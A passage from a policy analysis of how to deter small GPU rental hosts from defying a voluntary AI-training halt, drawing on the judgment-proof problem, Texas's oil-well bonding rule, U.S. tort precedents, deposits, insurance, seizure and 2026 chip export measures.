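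If the government seized the GPUs, it would normally owe their market value, but perhaps not the extra value created by the shortage. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Supreme Court let the government exclude the part of a tugboat's price that came from the government's own wartime demand for tugs. By the same reasoning, a host might receive close to the normal value of its machines, with nothing added for the shortage.

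Congress can pay compensation even when the Constitution doesn't require it. In December 2020 it created a $16 billion grant program for theaters, music venues and similar businesses that the pandemic had closed. Most applicants could receive 45% of their 2019 revenue, up to $10 million, and they had to have been operating on 29 February 2020. Owners could no longer inflate their 2019 revenue to get a larger grant, and the date requirement excluded new entrants. But the first grants arrived in late May 2021, more than a year after many venues had closed. With a delay that long, a GPU host with no savings would miss more than a dozen monthly loan payments.

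## Texas's bonding rule for oil drillers: liability when the operator cannot pay

Governments could try to penalize operators that defy the halt instead of paying them to stop, but fines and lawsuits have little effect on a firm that owns almost nothing. Texas had this problem with oil companies that went bankrupt and left the state to plug their wells. Starting in 2002, it required producers to guarantee part of the plugging cost in advance.

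### Penalties larger than an operator's assets

An operator is judgment-proof if it is too poor to pay the damages or fines a court could impose. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because a court could take only $30,000 in either case.

In Shavell's model, a firm chooses how much effort to put into precautions, worth *x* dollars, and more effort lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*). If an accident would do harm *L*, the best level of precaution for society minimizes

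*x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*.

A firm with assets *y* smaller than *L* minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*) × *y* instead, so it takes too little care, or none if *y* is low enough. It may also engage in dangerous activities it would avoid if it had to pay for all the harm.

A firm that could not pay its full liability has little reason to buy insurance. If a person with $30,000 insured against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

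The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay for harm only if it took less care than the law requires. Under strict liability, the firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was.

Suppose a GPU host with $100,000 in assets can spend $8,000 on checking its customers, which would halve the chance of a disastrous misuse from 10% to 5%. Under strict liability, the checks reduce the host's expected loss by $5,000, which is less than they cost. Under a negligence rule, the checks free the host from liability and save it $10,000, which is more than they cost. A training-only halt would depend on such checks, so the difference between the rules would matter.

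### How the Texas rule worked

The Texas legislature passed the bonding law in June 2001, and the rule took effect the following March. To renew its annual license, an oil or gas producer had to provide a bond, a letter of credit or a cash deposit, the options set out in the Railroad Commission of Texas's *Individual & Blanket Performance Bonds, Letters of Credit or Cash Deposits* (2005). With a bond, another company (the surety) promises to pay the state if the producer fails to meet its obligations. Sureties charged more to producers with weak finances or poor safety records, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

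Texas requires an operator with fewer than ten wells to post a $25,000 bond, according to a bond seller's guide, *Texas Oil and Gas Operations Blanket Performance Bond*. If the amount was similar in 2002, it was about a year's revenue for the smallest producers. A fifth of all producers had annual revenue below $26,601, in 2010 dollars.

In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Judson Boomhower (2019) used the rule to study how judgment-proof firms behave. He found that the rule substantially improved small firms' environmental records and reduced their output. Most of the production they gave up moved to larger firms with better records.

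The Railroad Commission assigns each producer a month for renewing its license, so the rule took effect for some firms in March 2002 and for others as late as February 2003. Firms couldn't choose when it applied to them. Boomhower could therefore compare output in the same month between firms that had already posted a bond and firms that did not yet have to. The study covers 10,489 operators and combines their monthly production with state records of abandoned wells, rule violations and blowouts (uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas).

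### Which producers left

Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* gives the share of firms that left the industry each year. The firms in the next table were all producing before 1997, and each year runs from March to February.

| Producers, by output | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002, as the rule took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
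| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| All | 9.2% | 14.9% |

Boomhower estimates that the rule raised the overall exit rate by between 4.5 and 7.5 percentage points. The highest estimate comes from a comparison with Louisiana, which made no such change that year. In 2003, the Texas exit rate fell to 5.5%, lower than in any of the previous five years, so some of the firms that left in 2002 would probably have closed soon anyway.

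The marketplace host with eight H100s takes in about $112,000 a year after the platform's fee. Adjusted for inflation, that revenue would put it in the second-smallest fifth of Texas producers, where the exit rate more than doubled.

Among the smallest 80% of producers, those that stayed in business cut their output by about 5% when they had to post a bond. License renewals in other years had no measurable effect. Small producers also sold many of their drilling rights. Among the smallest 60% of firms, 15.6% of leases changed hands in the year the firms had to post a bond, compared with 9.0% in the years before and after. For the most productive leases, the share more than tripled, from 3.9% to 12.8%.

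A bonding rule for GPU owners might also shift machines from small firms to larger ones. The GPUs would keep running, but organizers of a later halt would have fewer owners to contact, and those owners would have more to lose.

### What happened to the wells

An orphan well is an unplugged well whose owner has gone out of business. Firms that closed left about 16 orphan wells a month in total before the rule and about three afterwards. The state's list omits wells the state had plugged by 2014, so the earlier figure is probably too low and the actual drop larger.

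Violations of water protection rules fell by about 25% overall and by 33% among the smallest 80% of firms. Blowouts fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51% if Texas would have followed Louisiana's trend without the rule. Boomhower had trouble matching blowouts to individual firms, so that result is weaker evidence about small producers.

The bonds were still far too small to cover all the damage. Boomhower estimates that an average orphan well does $119,900 of harm, mostly by putting groundwater at risk, though the figure depends on many strong assumptions. The bonds covered only a sixth of Texas's cleanup costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* reports that the problem is getting worse again.

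Bankruptcy courts often find little money left for cleanup. "If the money is gone, the money is gone," the bankruptcy lawyer Kelli Norfleet said of such cases in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve* (2026).

### What a six-month halt would do to one host's choice

If a halt lasted six months and raised rents 2.5-fold, the indebted host would be $22,331 a month better off running than stopping, or about $134,000 over the six months. If it had a 25% chance of being held liable, the penalty would have to reach $536,000 to cancel that gain.

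But the host could never pay that much. It starts with $50,000 of equity, because its machines cost $250,000 and it owes $200,000. Running at the higher price would add about $87,000 in profit. A court could therefore take at most $137,000, and a 25% chance of losing that is an expected loss of about $34,000. The host would still come out about $100,000 ahead by running.

*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, distinguishes wrongdoers who avoid being caught from those who can't pay. The host might not be caught, and it couldn't pay a large fine if it were. Even a billion-dollar penalty would not deter it, because it can't pay more than $137,000. Raising the chance of punishment would work, but that chance would have to be about 98%.

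It has to be so high because obeying the halt would also cost the host nearly all its money. Six months of bills would come to $47,000, leaving about $3,000 of its $50,000. If solvency payments covered those bills, the host would have much more to lose by running during the halt.

| | Host with loan | Same host, if offered solvency payments for stopping | Host without debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from running for six months | $134,000 | $87,000 | $134,000 |
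| Most a court could take | $137,000 | $137,000 | $378,000 |
| Expected loss at a 25% chance | $34,000 | $34,000 | $94,000 |
| Chance of liability needed to deter it | 98% | 63% | 35% |

Solvency payments would therefore make penalties more effective. The figures use the machines' purchase price, although six months of normal aging would lower their value by about $25,000. For the indebted host, repaying about $28,000 of the loan offsets this loss.

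The table also assumes that victims can collect from the host's equity before anyone else does. Boomhower points out that a firm could eliminate its exposure to damages by pledging all its assets to a lender who ranks ahead of accident victims. Texas prevents this in the oil industry by giving the state first claim on an insolvent producer's assets. GPU lenders normally have first claim on the machines, so a host could borrow more against them when a halt began, withdraw the cash and leave victims with almost nothing. Courts can sometimes reverse such transfers, but victims would have to sue again.

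A large cloud provider's assets far exceed what it could gain by defying a halt, so lawsuits are a much more credible threat to it. CoreWeave also has valuable contracts to lose. The threat is weakest for owners who are close to insolvency and may prefer to gamble with their lenders' money.

### Ignoring a request that is not law

Even if a host never joined a voluntary halt, someone harmed by its GPUs could sue for negligence and argue that a careful operator would have stopped.

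American courts treat industry custom as evidence of what is reasonable, but not as conclusive proof. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for the loss of two coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs towing them had no working radios, so their captains missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

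A victim's lawyers could therefore point out that Amazon and Microsoft had stopped. The host couldn't defend itself just by showing that hundreds of other small providers kept going. But a jury might accept that stopping was easier for a company with other profitable businesses than for the owner of one server.

Hand later proposed in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947) that a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Stopping for six months would cost the host $134,000. For a possible disaster that would do $100 billion of damage, the host should therefore stop if its own server raises the probability by more than about one in 750,000. That threshold seems easy to exceed, but nobody would know the true probability, and a court might not count the extra profit created by the halt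 as a cost of stopping.

The host could also argue that it had no duty to protect strangers from its customers. Courts hesitate to hold a supplier responsible for someone else's crime unless the supplier could have foreseen it. If organizers wrote to each host, explaining the danger and asking it to stop, a host that continued would find it harder to claim it could not have known.

A host that had joined the halt would be easier to sue. If it had accepted a retainer for promising to stop, organizers could sue for breach of contract without showing that its GPUs hurt anyone. The contract could fix the damages in advance, but American courts refuse to enforce a sum out of proportion to the likely loss. They might let organizers recover the retainer plus a moderate amount, but would probably not make the owner of a single server pay $536,000.

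### Proving that one host caused the harm

Even if a host was careless, a victim normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the carelessness. This would be difficult if copies of a dangerous model were on a thousand servers, because the other 999 might have done the same damage. The victim would also need records of what each machine was running, which hosts often don't have.

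Courts have sometimes relaxed the requirement. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly towards a third man, who couldn't show whose shot had hit him. California's Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could prove he wasn't responsible. This approach works best when there are few suspects and all of them are in court.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court let a woman sue drug companies without knowing which one had made the pills that harmed her. Each company would pay in proportion to its share of the market. American courts have rarely applied this rule to other products. It would fit GPUs poorly because most of the machines running during a halt would be doing something harmless.

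Dividing liability by market share would also make the host's liability very small. If a million GPUs had kept running and caused $10 billion of damage, the owner of eight would owe $80,000. It could pay that, but a 25% chance of owing it would be an expected loss of only $20,000. The damage would have to reach $67 billion before the host's share came to $536,000, which it couldn't pay.

### Bonds, insurance and other remedies

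Texas required the first bonds nine months after passing its law and took another year to extend the requirement to the last producers. A bonding rule for GPU owners would therefore need to be in force long before an emergency. A marketplace could act sooner by requiring a deposit from anyone who lists GPUs.

A host could lose its deposit for running during a halt, so nobody would have to prove that it caused harm. The marketplace's billing records would also make a host that kept running much easier to catch. If a host expected a 90% chance of losing its deposit, a deposit of about $149,000 would offset its six-month gain.

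That would still drive the indebted host out of business. Borrowing $149,000 at 14% would cost it about $21,000 a year, less any interest earned on the deposit, and it makes about $6,000 a year in normal times. The host without debt makes about $88,000 a year and might be able to afford it. A smaller deposit would exclude fewer hosts but would be a weaker deterrent.

A bond from a surety would be cheaper, but the host would have less to lose, because the surety would pay the organizers and then try to recover the money from the host, which might not have it. A sensible surety would ask for collateral before issuing the bond, and a host with few assets would struggle to provide it.

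Compulsory insurance has a similar weakness. Shavell finds that it can make firms less careful if insurers can't observe what they do, because insured firms no longer risk their own assets. An insurer would have to know whether the GPUs were off, and charge more or refuse to pay if they weren't.

Requiring operators to hold a minimum level of assets can also exclude too many of them. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that might do several million dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would keep out owners with less who would gladly pay the $100,000. Shavell (2005), *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, applies the same objection to both kinds of requirement.

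If victims could sue the owner as well as the business, the owner's house and savings would be at risk. At a 25% chance of liability, the indebted host's owner would need about $399,000 of personal assets within a court's reach for the threat to outweigh the gain. Many owners of a single server probably have less. Personal liability would cost careful firms little, though, because they would not have to put up money in advance.

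Prison can deter people who have nothing to lose financially, and the Connally Act used that threat against shippers of hot oil. But Congress would have to pass a criminal law before the halt, because it could not punish hosts retroactively. It can sometimes impose civil liability retroactively. The Superfund law of 1980, for example, made companies pay to clean up waste that many had dumped legally years earlier. Such a law would influence hosts during a halt only if they expected it.

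Shavell suggests extending liability to parties that have more money and can control the wrongdoer. A marketplace can remove a host, and it gains less from each host than the host itself does. It would collect about $35,000 in fees from the eight-GPU host over the six months, so at a 25% chance of liability, a penalty of $140,000 per host would be enough to offset those fees. A marketplace with hundreds of hosts might not be able to pay that for all of them.

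Making customers liable would reduce what hosts could earn. If it drove away 40% of demand while owners withdrew 60% of capacity, the rent would rise by 50% instead of 150%, taking *e* + *h* as 1. The host's monthly gain from running would fall from $22,331 to about $13,000. Customers with the most to lose would leave first, and those who remained might be judgment-proof too.

Seizing GPUs shuts them down even if the owner is bankrupt, which a fine cannot do. Seizure would punish the host without debt most, because that host would lose $250,000 of equipment. The indebted host would lose only its $50,000 of equity, because American forfeiture law generally protects a lender that had no part in the offense.

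That host might even prefer seizure to obeying the halt. If inspectors took the machines after one month and the lender recovered its money from their sale, the host would keep that month's profit of $14,495. If it stopped for six months without compensation, it would end up with $3,000. Solvency payments would reverse that preference by letting a host that stopped keep its $50,000.

### What the laws of 2026 cover

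The federal measures closest to regulating GPU rental in 2026 aimed to keep foreign rivals, especially China, from using American chips. None gave the government a general power to order GPU owners to stop.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 in January (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). American export controls cover shipments of chips but generally not renting them out over the internet. The bill would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access and punish violations.

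The Remote Access Security Act could reach even a host with one server, because it sets no minimum size. But it applies only when a foreign person uses the chips from a different location, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026). A host in Ohio could therefore ignore it when renting to a customer in Texas. The bill leaves the Commerce Department to decide which chips, countries and uses to restrict, so it would have no effect until the department wrote rules. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

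The Senate had not voted on it by late July. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to add three other chip bills to the annual defense package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would ban China's remote access to the most advanced chips (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

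Penalties for export control violations include prison, fines and loss of the right to export, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The Compute Law Blog puts the civil maximum at $374,474 per violation. That is almost three times what the indebted host could pay, so the threat of prison would matter more to such a host than the size of the fine.

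On 16 November, without waiting for Congress, the Commerce Department began requiring a license for chips going to any data center that would provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Russia and certain other countries. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Eight H100s are about 1% of that. The rule also makes overseas data centers that serve such companies identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Those records could help organizers find out who was using some foreign neoclouds during a halt.

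Illinois's SB 315 concerns AI developers and has a revenue threshold of $500 million. The eight-GPU host's $112,000 is far below that. CoreWeave earns more than $500 million in an average month, but it rents out computing power and does not develop the models.

Congress may go further after the Democrats' victory in the November elections. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for AI liability rules and for government authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. Both were still proposals at the start of December. Authority over deployment might apply only to the developer that releases a model, so a law meant to stop small GPU providers would have to cover companies that run models for others.
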